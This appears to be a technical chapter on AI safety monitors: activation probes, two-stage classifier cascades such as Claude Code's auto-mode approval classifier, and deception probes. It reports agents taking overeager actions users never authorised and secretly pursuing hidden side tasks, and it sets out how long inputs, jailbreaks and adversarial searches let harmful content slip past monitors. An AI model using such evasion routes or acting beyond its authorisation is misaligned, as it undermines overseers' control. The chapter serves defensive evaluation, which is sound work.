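The test data had nine sets, four harmless and five malicious. The ordinary short prompts were now all about coding. To make long harmless inputs, the team surrounded real coding requests with related code repositories until the inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. It made long attacks in a similar way, placing a harmful request at the start of the code, at the end, or just before the last repository. For the "known jailbreaks", the team disguised its short attacks with published tricks. For the automated red-teaming set, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote short attacks as stories, and a second model checked that each rewritten prompt still drew a harmful answer.

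Long attacks, jailbreaks and red-teaming prompts were therefore unfamiliar to the probes, while multi-turn attacks were merely rare, at 1.3% of the training set.

### Why averaging hides a short passage

A linear probe's calculation amounts to scoring every token with the same learned weights and averaging the scores:

f = (1/n) · Σ sⱼ

Here n is the number of tokens and sⱼ is the score of token j. Suppose k tokens belong to a harmful passage and score a on average, while the others score b on average. Then

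f = b + (k/n) · (a − b)

Suppose a probe raises an alarm when f, the mean token score, is above zero. A harmful passage of 100 tokens averages 4, and the other tokens in the prompt average −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, f is 1.5 and the probe raises an alarm. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, f is −0.9994, almost the same as without the passage, and the probe raises no alarm.

A lower threshold for long texts wouldn't solve this. If token scores vary independently with standard deviation σ, the average score of n harmless tokens has standard deviation σ/√n, so the passage shifts the average by k(a − b)/(σ√n) standard deviations. With σ equal to 1, that is 35 standard deviations at 200 tokens and about 0.5 at 900,000. Real texts also differ in subject, which spreads their averages further apart.

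The measured effect was about as bad as the formula suggests. Kramár and colleagues' averaging probe missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones. An overall miss rate could hide this, as with the unusual fraud earlier. If 20 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges in the running example were in very long documents, a monitor with these miss rates would miss about 154 exchanges, compared with 137 if all were short.

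In an earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found the same weakness in probes for bioweapons requests. Their averaging probe did worse than the smallest language model they tested, which used about 0.6% of the largest model's computation. When they changed only how the probe combined token scores at test time, leaving its training the same, it did better than a model using 2% of the largest model's computation but still worse than one using 9%.

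An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one. It computes two numbers for each token, a harm score vⱼ and a relevance score qⱼ, and combines them as

f = Σ exp(qⱼ) · vⱼ / Σ exp(qⱼ)

Usually a probe has several such "heads" and adds up their outputs. This helps only if the relevance scores are far enough apart. If the harmful tokens' relevance exceeds that of the others by g, their share of the total weight is

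k · exp(g) / (k · exp(g) + n − k)

In the 200-token prompt, the harmful passage gets half the attention weight even when the score gap g is zero. In the 900,000-token prompt, g has to reach 9.1 for the passage to get the same share, and training on short prompts doesn't push the probe to separate the scores that widely. In the results Kramár and colleagues report, the attention probe missed 87.9% of the long attacks and flagged none of the long harmless inputs. These results point to missed attacks as the problem, although the paper says attention probes raise too many false alarms on long inputs.

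### Maxima, moving averages and windows

A probe can avoid dilution by using the highest token score, f = max sⱼ. Adding harmless text then can't lower the result, but it can raise it, because every extra token is another chance of an unusually high score. If one harmless token in a million exceeds the threshold, and token scores are independent, the probe flags a harmless text of 1,000 tokens about 0.1% of the time and one of 900,000 tokens about 59% of the time.

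Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, analyse a similar problem inside language models, which have to find one relevant passage among N distracting ones. The highest score among the distractors grows with N, so the relevant passage needs a lead that grows at least as fast as √(log N). Going from 1,000 to 900,000 distractors raises √(log N) by only about 40%. By analogy, a modestly higher threshold might control the false alarms of a maximum-based probe, but a developer who sets the threshold on short prompts will set it too low for long ones.

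Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used an exponential moving average, which smooths the scores before taking the maximum:

EMAⱼ = α · sⱼ + (1 − α) · EMAⱼ₋₁

They set α to 0.5, so each token counts half as much as the one after it. In the example above, five consecutive harmful tokens raise the moving average from −1 to about 3.8, however long the text is. But the last three tokens carry 87.5% of the weight, so a brief run of high scores in harmless text has nearly the same effect.

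A rolling-window probe smooths more by averaging the scores in every stretch of w consecutive tokens and taking the highest average. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) introduced this method for probes, and Kramár and colleagues then used attention weights to average the scores within each window of 10 tokens. If token scores are independent, a plain average of 10 varies about a third as much as a single score, so chance peaks are much rarer. A harmful passage of 10 tokens or more still fills a whole window.

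The table gives the study's results in percent. The first two columns of figures are miss rates and the last two are false-alarm rates.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Harmless multi-turn security chats flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 8.2 |
| Linear, moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 75.4 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
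| Attention in training, maximum in use | 8.4 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 70.5 |
| Attention with rolling windows | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 11.5 |

These five probes have similar miss rates on short attacks, between 8% and 14%, but on long attacks their miss rates range from zero to nearly 100%. The two probes that missed the fewest long attacks also flagged the most harmless text. The rolling-window probe missed slightly more long attacks than those two but avoided most of their false alarms, and the team selected it for further experiments.

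As an alternative, the team added long inputs to the training set. An attention probe trained this way missed 1.3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless inputs. Training cost 22 times as much, because the activations for texts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the processors' memory. The extra data helped less against other kinds of attack. The miss rate fell from 35.9% to 29.3% on multi-turn attacks and from 43.4% to 35.5% on red-teaming prompts.

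Another approach is to weight the training loss towards the tokens that matter most for the verdict, as Cunningham and colleagues did in their later work, *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Their probe can then confidently classify the opening of an exchange as harmless, even if later text makes the whole exchange harmful.

The best method depends on the inputs. When Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on public datasets where training and test examples came from the same source, the plain attention probe ranked at or near the top. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which applies probes to company reporting on environmental, social and governance issues, found that using only the last token worked best for environmental content, while taking the maximum across tokens worked best for social and governance content.

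Validating only on familiar inputs tells a developer little about how a monitor will perform on unfamiliar ones. In the Gemini study, the training run that did best on the validation set often did much worse on the test sets than the best of the 100 runs. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also found that a large model with only its final layer retrained had significantly higher validation loss than fully trained classifiers with the same test performance.

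### The probe against larger models

Kramár and colleagues compared the rolling-window probe with three prompted Gemini models: Flash Lite, the cheapest, then Flash and Pro. The first five rows show miss rates and the last two show false-alarm rates, all in percent.

| Test set | Rolling-window probe | Flash Lite | Flash | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks | 8.6 | 11.4 | 8.6 | 16.0 |
| Long attacks | 3.0 | 55.4 | 6.1 | 13.4 |
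| Multi-turn attacks | 26.3 | 27.4 | 13.5 | 20.9 |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4 | 10.6 | 8.7 | 10.6 |
| Automated red-teaming | 42.5 | 41.8 | 20.7 | 33.9 |
| Harmless short coding prompts | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Harmless multi-turn security chats | 11.5 | 14.8 | 19.7 | 13.1 |

The probe and Flash missed the same share of short attacks, the only kind well represented in training. The probe missed about twice as many multi-turn attacks and red-teaming prompts as Flash, but fewer long attacks and far fewer known jailbreaks.

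The probe missed 26% of the multi-turn attacks and 3% of the long ones, even though it trained on 41 multi-turn attacks and no long ones, so the number of training examples doesn't explain this pattern. A likelier explanation is that a long attack contains a passage much like a short attack, which the probe only has to find. In a multi-turn attack the harm may emerge from the conversation as a whole, and a story can disguise every sentence of a request. If so, whether the probe catches an attack depends more on how closely the harmful passage resembles the training data than on whether the setting is new.

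The gap on long attacks could well be due to chance. The published percentages imply that the probe missed 7 of 231 and Flash missed 14. The gap also reversed when the team gave misses less weight in choosing thresholds, with the probe then missing 10.0% of long attacks. The gap on multi-turn attacks, where the probe missed 68 of 259 and Flash missed 35, is too large to be due to chance. But Flash flagged more security conversations in general, including 12 of the 61 harmless ones against the probe's 7, so part of its advantage reflects a lower threshold for flagging.

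The red-teaming gap is the largest, but it isn't inherent to probes. A version of the rolling-window probe that took the maximum over single tokens at inference time missed 23.0% of these prompts, close to Flash's 20.7%. It flagged more harmless security questions than the selected probe (12.8% against 6.7%), and its results varied much more between training runs, so the team did not select it.

Pro, the larger and more expensive model, missed more attacks than Flash in all five attack sets. It also flagged fewer inputs in all four harmless sets, so it seems to have applied a stricter standard for calling something an attack. These models return a verdict rather than a score, so the team had no threshold to adjust. It tried eight other prompts instead. Changing the prompt could trade false alarms for misses, but none of the eight beat the original on both. A probe distilled from Pro would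 probably have missed those extra attacks too.

All these rates measure errors against labels that come from experts or from how the team built each set, and the team suspects that some labels are wrong. The study does not report how often the probe and Flash disagreed. Each missed about 37 of the 431 short attacks, so they could have disagreed on none, if they missed the same ones, or on up to about 74, if they missed entirely different ones. On the 259 multi-turn attacks, they disagreed on between 33 and 103. Some of their errors probably differed, since a combination of the two made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone.

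Only an input-by-input comparison can settle this. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) illustrates why on a small scale. It compares a probe's verdicts when the same model runs with a different batch size or numerical precision, changes that should not matter. Overall accuracy hardly moved, but two to nine times as many individual verdicts changed as the change in accuracy suggested, because new errors and new correct verdicts cancelled out.

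### Deception probes and writing style

A developer can easily measure whether real inputs are longer than the training examples, but a change in writing style is harder to spot. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) studies linear probes meant to detect deceptive answers from a model's activations, using Google's Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In the main set of examples, the models were instructed to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely, and the probes read the activations at the last token of the answer.

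On ordinary test examples the probes were almost perfect, with an AUROC of at least 0.998. Across eight changes to the style of the text, including pirate talk, slang, poetry, sarcasm and formal academic prose, average AUROC fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and to 0.485, no better than guessing, for the 27-billion-parameter model.

The larger model's activations did hold a stable sign of deception, but the original probes had learned features that went with deception only in one style. When the study added examples in four of the styles to the training data and tested the new probes on the other four, average AUROC was 0.979 for the smaller model and 0.983 for the larger.

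Other tests in the study help explain why. A probe limited to one direction in activation space reached an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while five or more directions recovered most of the signal. Deception apparently leaves several weak traces, and a probe trained on uniform text can rely on whichever ones work for that text. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* supports this account. The directions its probes weighted most heavily seemed to encode surface features of the training source. The researchers had a language model judge whether each direction reflected deception in general, based on the examples that scored highest and lowest on it. Probes restricted to the approved directions closed 78% of the gap to the best possible selection on a test about insider trading, but only 25% on one about sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms.

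A serious caveat to the recovery result is that the system prompt told the model whether to lie. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* acknowledges that probes may detect this instruction rather than the deception. A model that decides to deceive on its own would have no such instruction in its context. Models also sometimes answered correctly despite being told to lie, so between 29% and 41% of the answers labelled deceptive may have been true.

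### How far broader training data helps

The four extra styles prepared the probes for new styles, a fairly modest change. Preparing a detector for new kinds of lie seems harder. Anthropic researchers collected lies that open models told in 12 settings and fine-tuned the same models to say whether they had lied. On familiar kinds of lie, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. When the team trained on half the kinds and tested on the other half, AUROC was only about 0.70 to 0.75, and larger models often did better as judges with only a prompt and no fine-tuning.

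Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues got much better results with far more data in *Telling FIBS* (2026). They assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of examples, labelled by whether the model states something it believes to be false. Most are short, artificial conversations. They then tested the probes on SHADE-Arena, where an AI agent does an ordinary task while secretly pursuing another that the user never asked for. After each step, they inserted a question asking whether the agent had done anything the user had not requested, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no".

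Performance on these unfamiliar tasks improved as training data was added, and was still improving at the full training set. For the largest Qwen3.5 model, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, against 97.7% for the strongest monitor that read the agent's actions as text. The gap was wider at a practical threshold of 1% false alarms, where one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the secret task began than a monitor based on Kimi K3, a large open model that costs orders of magnitude more to run.

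The comparison somewhat favours the probes. The text monitors did not see the agent's reasoning, which an expensive judge in deployment often could. Hollinsworth and colleagues also set each threshold on the test data they used to measure recall. In the long episodes of a second benchmark, BashArena, general questions produced false alarms, so they had to ask specifically about a "hidden side task", and a developer would not always know what to ask. They warn that false alarms may be a problem in realistic use.

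The experiment also doesn't separate variety from quantity, because even the smallest training sets drew equally on all 28 families. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) reports a similar result for probes that detect malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads. Larger training sets narrowed the gap between performance on the training data and in new settings. Probes trained in one language worked well in another, so some changes of form caused little trouble even without extra data.

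For some probes, changing the system prompt may help more than adding training data. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 deception probes and attributes 70.6% of the variation in their performance to the choice of system prompt, far more than to the training data, the layer or the way of combining tokens. Prompts written for specific types of deception raised AUROC by 0.108 on average. The paper therefore recommends several narrow probes over one universal detector. Each narrow probe would raise fewer false alarms on its own type of deception, but a type nobody had identified would have no probe.

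## Errors in two-stage review

A harmful input can get through a two-stage review, or cascade, in two ways. The first stage may clear it, so the second never receives it, or the first may flag it and the second clear it.

### How misses and costs combine

Suppose a system blocks an input only if both stages flag it. The first stage misses a share m₁ of the harmful inputs and passes on the rest, 1 − m₁. The second stage clears a share m₂ of the harmful inputs it receives. The total miss rate is

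M = m₁ + (1 − m₁) · m₂

If each stage misses 10% of the harmful inputs it reviews, the system misses 19% of all harmful inputs. False alarms become rarer, because both stages have to flag the same harmless input. If the first stage flags a share f₁ of harmless inputs and the second flags a share f₂ of those, the total false-alarm rate is f₁ · f₂.

However good the second stage is, it can't bring the overall miss rate below the first stage's miss rate, m₁. But it can remove false alarms, so the developer can reduce m₁ by setting a lower first-stage threshold than users would tolerate if every flag led to a refusal.

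The average cost per input is

C = c₁ + e · c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages and e is the share of inputs that the first stage escalates. When harm is rare, nearly all escalated inputs are false alarms, so e is close to f₁.

In the running example, e is 1%. If the expensive judge reads the 10,000 flagged exchanges, it removes all 9,100 false alarms for a hundredth of the cost of reading everything. The judge makes no errors when measured against its own verdicts, so m₂ is zero and the total miss rate stays at the monitor's 10%. The total miss rate would be higher if the second stage were weaker than the judge.

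The formula for total compute closely matches a real system. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built a cascade whose first stage used about a third as much compute per exchange as its second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit per exchange, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it, the same share the team reports. Halving the escalation rate would reduce the total by only 12%. Reducing the first stage's compute saves much more. When the team later replaced that stage with a probe, the system used about an eighth as much compute as the original cascade.

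The miss formula needs more care because m₂ refers only to harmful inputs that the first stage has flagged, and developers often test each stage separately. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card (July 2025) reports a recall of 96.0% for the fast classifier that picks out content about biology and 83.8% for the reasoning model that reviews it. Multiplying them gives a combined recall of 80.4%, or a total miss rate of 19.6%.

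That figure is not a good estimate for real traffic. OpenAI tested the reasoning model on deliberately hard cases, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, so the model probably misses fewer ordinary dangerous requests. OpenAI tested the classifier on samples that resembled its traffic but were labelled only as biology or not, so the classifier might miss dangerous biology more or less often than biology in general.

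Even on a shared test set, multiplying the two recalls is correct only if the stages err independently. With these miss rates, 4.0% and 16.2%, the combined miss rate would be 16.2% if the second stage also missed everything the first one missed, and 20.2% if their misses never overlapped. Overlap can matter much more for false alarms. Two stages that each flag 1% of harmless inputs would together flag 1% if their false alarms coincided, 0.01% if they were independent, and none if they never overlapped.

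*Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for penetration testing, uses likelihood ratios to describe how the two stages combine. A stage's likelihood ratio is its recall divided by its false-alarm rate. If the stages are independent, multiplying both ratios by the odds that an input is harmful gives the odds that an input flagged by both stages is harmful. If the second stage only repeats the first one's errors, its ratio is 1 and it adds nothing. *Agentic Security* warns that this tends to happen when both stages are the same model with different prompts.

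### Claude Code's approval classifier

Anthropic uses this kind of cascade in Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Users approved 93% of these requests, and many stopped paying close attention. In "auto mode", a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) explains the design and gives error rates for each stage.

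Both stages use Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the first stage, the model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands and gives a one-token verdict. It is told to err on the side of blocking. If the verdict is to block, the model gets the same prompt in the second stage, except that the final instruction is to reason carefully. The server has already processed nearly all of that prompt, so c₂ comes mostly from the reasoning.

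Some actions never reach the classifier because fixed rules allow them first. These include edits to files inside the project and the use of tools that can't change anything, such as file search. If the rules allow a harmful action, neither classifier stage can catch it.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real "overeager" actions where the agent went beyond what the user had authorised, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data outside. The first two rows show Anthropic's figures, in percent, and the last row is calculated from them.

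| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 8.5 | 6.6 | 1.8 |
| Both stages | 0.4 | 17 | 5.7 |
| Share of first-stage flags that the second stage clears | 95.3 | 11.1 | 4.0 |

The first stage flags 93.4% of the overeager actions and the full system blocks 83%, so the second stage upholds 88.9% (83/93.4) of the overeager actions it receives and clears the other 11.1%. Most of the system's misses come from this second stage, which uses reasoning, although it's the more careful of the two.

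In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the risky step, such as a deletion or a force-push (which overwrites a project's shared history), but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, the classifier might have treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission for a force-push the user never mentioned, or treated approval of an earlier, similar action as permission for the new one.

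Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the prompt but found no change that did more good than harm. Another experiment suggests why. A version of the classifier that was given only the agent's commands had the lowest miss rate, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. The classifier needs the user's messages to recognise false alarms, but it sometimes reads too much consent into them when the action is dangerous.

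The second stage still does far more than repeat the first. Its likelihood ratio is 0.889/0.047, or about 19, compared with 11 for the first stage. If one action in a thousand were dangerous, about 1% of the first stage's blocks would be correct, compared with 17% for the full system. This doesn't refute the warning in *Agentic Security*, because the second stage reasons at length and the first can't. Many of the first stage's false alarms are also easy to reverse, because they are the intended result of telling it to block when in doubt.

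Without the second stage, auto mode would hardly be usable. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries another approach, but after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session it has to stop and ask the user. The second stage lowers the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%, so an agent doing harmless work would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 actions instead of about 235.

With only 52 overeager actions, the miss rates are imprecise. Nine misses out of 52 is 17.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The second stage's own share is even less certain, since it rests on five or six cleared actions, and could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 24%. (The first stage's 6.6% isn't a whole number of actions out of 52, so it may be an average over several runs.)

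The measured m₁ is probably also too low for new actions, because Anthropic tuned the first stage on the same 52 actions used to measure it. The 52 came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

The estimated miss rate on data leaks is much more precise, with an interval of about 4.4% to 7.3%, but it comes from synthetic examples. Whether 17% is acceptable depends on the alternative. Anthropic considers auto mode substantially better than running the agent with no checks and arguably worse than careful manual approval. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which the classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than human reviewers did. After that test, in August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most subscribers.

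### When a cascade beats its own second stage

In the Claude Code figures, the second stage adds misses at one fixed setting. But a developer can adjust both thresholds, and with the right settings a cascade can outperform its second stage running alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found this in their 2025 study of classifiers for bioweapons requests, the same study that introduced the moving-average probe.

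They trained classifiers of five sizes, from XS to XL, on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. They also tried methods that save compute by reusing the XL model's computation, assuming that XL is the model answering the user. One was the moving-average probe. Another, the suffix probe, added a question about biological harm to the end of the prompt and read the activations at the last token. They also retrained only the model's last layer as a classifier.

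The table gives costs as a percentage of the XL model's cost. The figures for the moving-average probe and the retrained layer are illustrative because the true ones are confidential. The last column shows the largest share of harmless traffic that each monitor could escalate with the whole cascade costing a tenth as much as XL. These shares come from the cost formula, with XL as the second stage.

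| First stage | Cost | Performance on its own | Largest escalated share for a tenfold saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 25 | – | Not possible |
| M | 9 | – | 1% |
| XL, last layer retrained | 4.25 | About the same as L | 5.75% |
| Suffix probe | 3 | Between S and M | 7% |
| S | 2 | – | 8% |
| XS | 0.6 | – | 9.4% |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1 | Between S and M | 9.9% |

The moving-average probe and the retrained layer were the best first stages. Either could cut the system's cost more than tenfold without significantly reducing its performance, which the team measured by averaging recall over false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale. The retrained layer was generally better, but the probe did best when the total cost had to stay below 5% of XL's, because according to the formula it could then escalate 4.9% of harmless prompts, while the retrained layer could escalate only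 0.75%.

The retrained layer did much better on the test data than its validation loss suggested. The team thinks it generalised well to new kinds of prompt because it was built on a larger model.

At some thresholds, the cascade did slightly better than XL alone, even though the first stage can only take inputs away from XL. The team's explanation is that the two classifiers make different errors, so a first stage with a low threshold removes many more of XL's false alarms than of its correct detections.

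Suppose a strong classifier, run on the million exchanges, flags 950 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 1,000 harmless ones. Suppose also that a weak first stage with a low threshold clears 1% of harmful exchanges and 80% of harmless ones, and passes the rest to the strong classifier. If the two classifiers' errors are independent, the first stage removes about 10 of the correct flags and 800 of the false alarms. The developer can then lower the strong classifier's threshold until the system is back to 1,000 false alarms. If the lower threshold catches more than 10 additional harmful exchanges, the cascade catches more of them than the strong classifier alone, with the same number of false alarms. If the first stage also flagged every harmless exchange that the strong classifier flags, it would remove no false alarms, and there would be nothing to gain.

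Other studies also suggest that probes and language models make different errors. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that their probe's scores complemented those of a separate classifier, and they combined the two in the second stage of their final system. The system flagged only 0.05% of production traffic. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* tests a probe combined with several language models. Averaging the probe's scores with those of a fine-tuned one-billion-parameter model improved the result, even though that model alone did worse than the probe. Only the strongest model tested, a prompted Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, gained nothing in peak performance from the probe, though the combination came close to that peak with much less computation.

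When two monitors' scores are averaged, a high score from one can offset a low score from the other. In the 2025 study, however, the first stage only filtered, so XL could not catch harmful prompts that the first stage had cleared. With a high first-stage threshold, the cascade could do worse than the first stage alone. The two stages' errors were uncorrelated only on a fixed set of prompts, and an attacker who learns to get prompts past the first stage avoids XL entirely.

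### Escalating only the uncertain middle

All the cascades so far escalate everything the first stage flags. A developer can instead accept the cheap monitor's verdict at both ends of its range and escalate only the scores in between. With a lower threshold τ₁ and an upper threshold τ₂, the rule for an input with score s is:

- if s ≤ τ₁, clear it;
- if τ₁ < s < τ₂, use the second stage's verdict;
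- if s ≥ τ₂, flag it.

If a share a of harmful inputs scores below τ₁ and a share b falls in the band, the total miss rate is a + b · m₂, where m₂ is now the share of harmful inputs in the band that the second stage clears.

Kramár and colleagues used this rule to combine their rolling-window probe with a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash. To choose the thresholds, they started with Flash classifying every input, then assigned inputs to the probe from the two ends of its score range. They began with whichever end added less weighted error per Flash call saved. The best combination sent about 8% of inputs to Flash (about 3% according to an appendix) and had a lower weighted error than either classifier alone. Another setting had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost.

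The improvement must come from which inputs the probe passes on. The probe's weighted error was 2.64% and Flash's was 2.04%, so sending a random 8% of inputs to Flash would give about 2.59%. Getting below 2.04% requires the probe to pass on many inputs that it gets wrong and Flash gets right, and to keep some that it gets right and Flash would get wrong, which is further evidence that their errors differ.

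The evidence is suggestive at best, because the error bars are wide and overlap at most settings. They may also be too narrow, because Kramár and colleagues calculated them as if the cascade's error were a weighted average of the two classifiers' errors, which leaves out the uncertainty about how well the band selects inputs. The probe's contribution to the error bars reflects only the variation between training runs, not the limited size of the test set. The team also chose the best setting using the test results. The share of inputs in the band could be quite different on real traffic, where attacks are much rarer than in the test data.

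To compare the two ways of escalating, suppose the monitor in the running example gives scores between 0 and 1 and flags everything above 0.5.

| Monitor's score | Judge: harmful | Judge: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 70 | 969,930 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 30 | 19,970 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 300 | 8,700 |
| Above 0.9 | 600 | 400 |

Suppose also that the second stage has the same error rates as Claude Code's reasoning stage, so it clears 11.1% of the harmful exchanges it receives and upholds 4.7% of the false alarms, regardless of score. In practice, it would probably clear a smaller share of the harmful exchanges with the highest scores.

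| Scores escalated | Second-stage reviews | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 10,000 | 200 | 428 |
| Above 0.2 | 30,000 | 173 | 1,366 |
| 0.2 to 0.9 | 29,000 | 107 | 1,747 |

The band saves very little compared with escalating everything above 0.2, because so few exchanges score above 0.9. Its main effect is on errors. The second stage can no longer clear the 600 harmful exchanges that score above 0.9, so misses fall from 173 to 107, but it also can't correct the 400 false alarms in that range. If the expensive judge were the second stage, the band would lose its advantage, because both rules would miss the same 70 exchanges and only the band would leave false alarms.

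The position of the band matters as much as its width. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* centres the band on the median score and escalates a chosen percentage of inputs on either side. This suited the test sets because half their inputs were high-stakes, which put the median roughly at the boundary between the two groups. In the running example, 97% of the traffic scores below 0.2, so the 10% of exchanges closest to the median would too. The second stage would receive 100,000 exchanges, of which at most 70 would be harmful, and it would receive none of the 10,000 that the monitor flags.

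A band with fixed limits avoids this problem. *StepShield* (2026), a study of monitors for AI agents that go beyond their instructions, uses a cheap checker to settle every step it scores at 0.40 or below, or at 0.80 or above. A language model judges the remaining 25.8%. If the checker costs practically nothing, this saves 74.2% of the cost of judging every step. The escalated share stayed between 25.1% and 26.9% as the rate of rogue behaviour varied from 1% to 20%. The saving is therefore predictable, but it counts every rogue step that scores 0.40 or below as one that didn't need judging.

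No band can correct a confident miss, which is a harmful input that scores below τ₁. For example, a linear probe would give the 900,000-token prompt with a short harmful passage almost the same score as a harmless prompt. Flash missed only 6% of long attacks like this, but it would never receive them in a cascade behind that probe.

Raising τ₂ or using a better second stage would make no difference to these inputs. Lowering τ₁ would bring some of them into the band, along with many harmless ones. In the example, only 70 of the 970,000 exchanges below 0.2 are harmful, so the second stage would have to read nearly 14,000 exchanges, on average, to find each one. Its verdicts on the escalated exchanges would not show how many harmful ones remain below the threshold.

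## Adversarial inputs

The error rates so far come from inputs that somebody collected or users happened to send. An attacker picks inputs because the monitor clears them, and can send the same one repeatedly. So the monitor's average agreement with the judge is very weak evidence of how many of the attacker's inputs will get through.

### Why average agreement gives no protection

Let D be the set of inputs that the monitor clears and the judge would flag, and let e be D's share of ordinary traffic. Write P(x) for input x's share of ordinary traffic and Q(x) for its share of the attacker's inputs. Suppose that no input is more than k times as common among the attacker's inputs as in ordinary traffic, so that Q(x) ≤ k · P(x) for every x. Adding this up over all the inputs in D gives

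Q(D) ≤ k · P(D) = ke

Therefore, at most a fraction ke of the attacker's inputs can fall in D. In the running example, D contains 100 of the 1,000,000 exchanges, so e is 0.0001. If k is 10, at most 0.1% of the attacker's inputs can fall in D, and if k is 100, at most 1% can. Once k reaches 10,000, the bound is 100%.

Attackers can easily reach such values of k. The judge would flag one exchange in 1,000, so an attacker who sends only requests that the judge would flag has a k of at least 1,000. The bound is then at least 10%, which is the monitor's miss rate. An attacker who sends only the 100 exchanges that the monitor misses, in their usual proportions, has a k of 10,000, and all of them get through. Attackers can also write prompts that no ordinary user would send, for which P(x) is zero and no value of k is large enough.

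Even a much better monitor that missed only one of 1,000 harmful exchanges would have the same problem. An attacker who found the exchange that the monitor missed could send it repeatedly and succeed every time.

The bound describes the worst case, though. To get near it, an attacker has to find inputs in D that also draw useful answers from the model. The judge also has to be able to catch them, since otherwise the failure has little to do with replacing the judge.

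### Finding the disagreements

Researchers have mostly studied this search in image classifiers. *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared compressed networks with the originals. One compressed network, whose weights had been rounded to save memory, disagreed with its original on only 62 of 10,000 test images. The team's program made random changes to an image, such as noise or blur, and favoured changes that made the two networks' outputs differ more. It found a disagreement from every starting image, after about 30 trials on average.

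The program succeeded from every starting image for all 21 pairs of networks. It needed the fewest trials, between four and six, for distilled students. One student was slightly more accurate than its teacher (87.6% against 87.5%), and the program still needed fewer than six trials.

An attacker has a harder search than the program, which could read the probabilities from both networks and counted disagreements of any kind. An attacker usually learns only whether the service refused, and needs harmful inputs that the monitor clears.

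In *Faithful Knowledge Distillation*, Lamb, Brunel and colleagues (2023) appear to have been the first to measure how student and teacher diverge as larger changes to the input are allowed, although Tian and colleagues had already shown that a search could find disagreements. Lamb and colleagues call an image x an adversarial disagreement example if the student and teacher agree on x but disagree on some altered image x′ in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. They measure agreement as the share of test images on which the two networks agree and for which a search finds no such x′.

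The teachers had been trained to resist small changes, and the students were roughly 40% to 50% smaller. The table gives agreement in percent, with ε as a share of the full brightness range.

| Images | Largest change per pixel | Standard distillation | Faithful distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.5% | 96.3 | 97.3 |
| MNIST | 20% | 68.7 | 91.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 1.6% | 86.8 | 93.1 |
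| Fashion-MNIST | 7.8% | 43.6 | 78.8 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 1.6% | 60 | 80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.8% | 13 | 43 |

Faithful distillation, the team's own training method, searches at each step for the small change that makes the student's and teacher's probabilities differ most, then trains the student to match the teacher on the altered image. It improves agreement a great deal, though a rival method did slightly better on clothing images. The true agreement could be lower throughout, because a stronger search might find more disagreements. The CIFAR-10 figures are also rough, because the teacher was right on only 63% of the original photographs and the whole-number percentages suggest a small test sample.

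Lamb and colleagues also calculated a guaranteed limit on how far the student's probabilities could be from the teacher's for any input within the permitted change. Unlike average agreement, this limit holds whichever of those inputs an attacker chooses. But it was weak, averaging 0.86 out of a possible 1 on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 3.1%, even with faithful distillation. Text is harder still, because an attacker can reword a whole prompt and need not stay close to the original.

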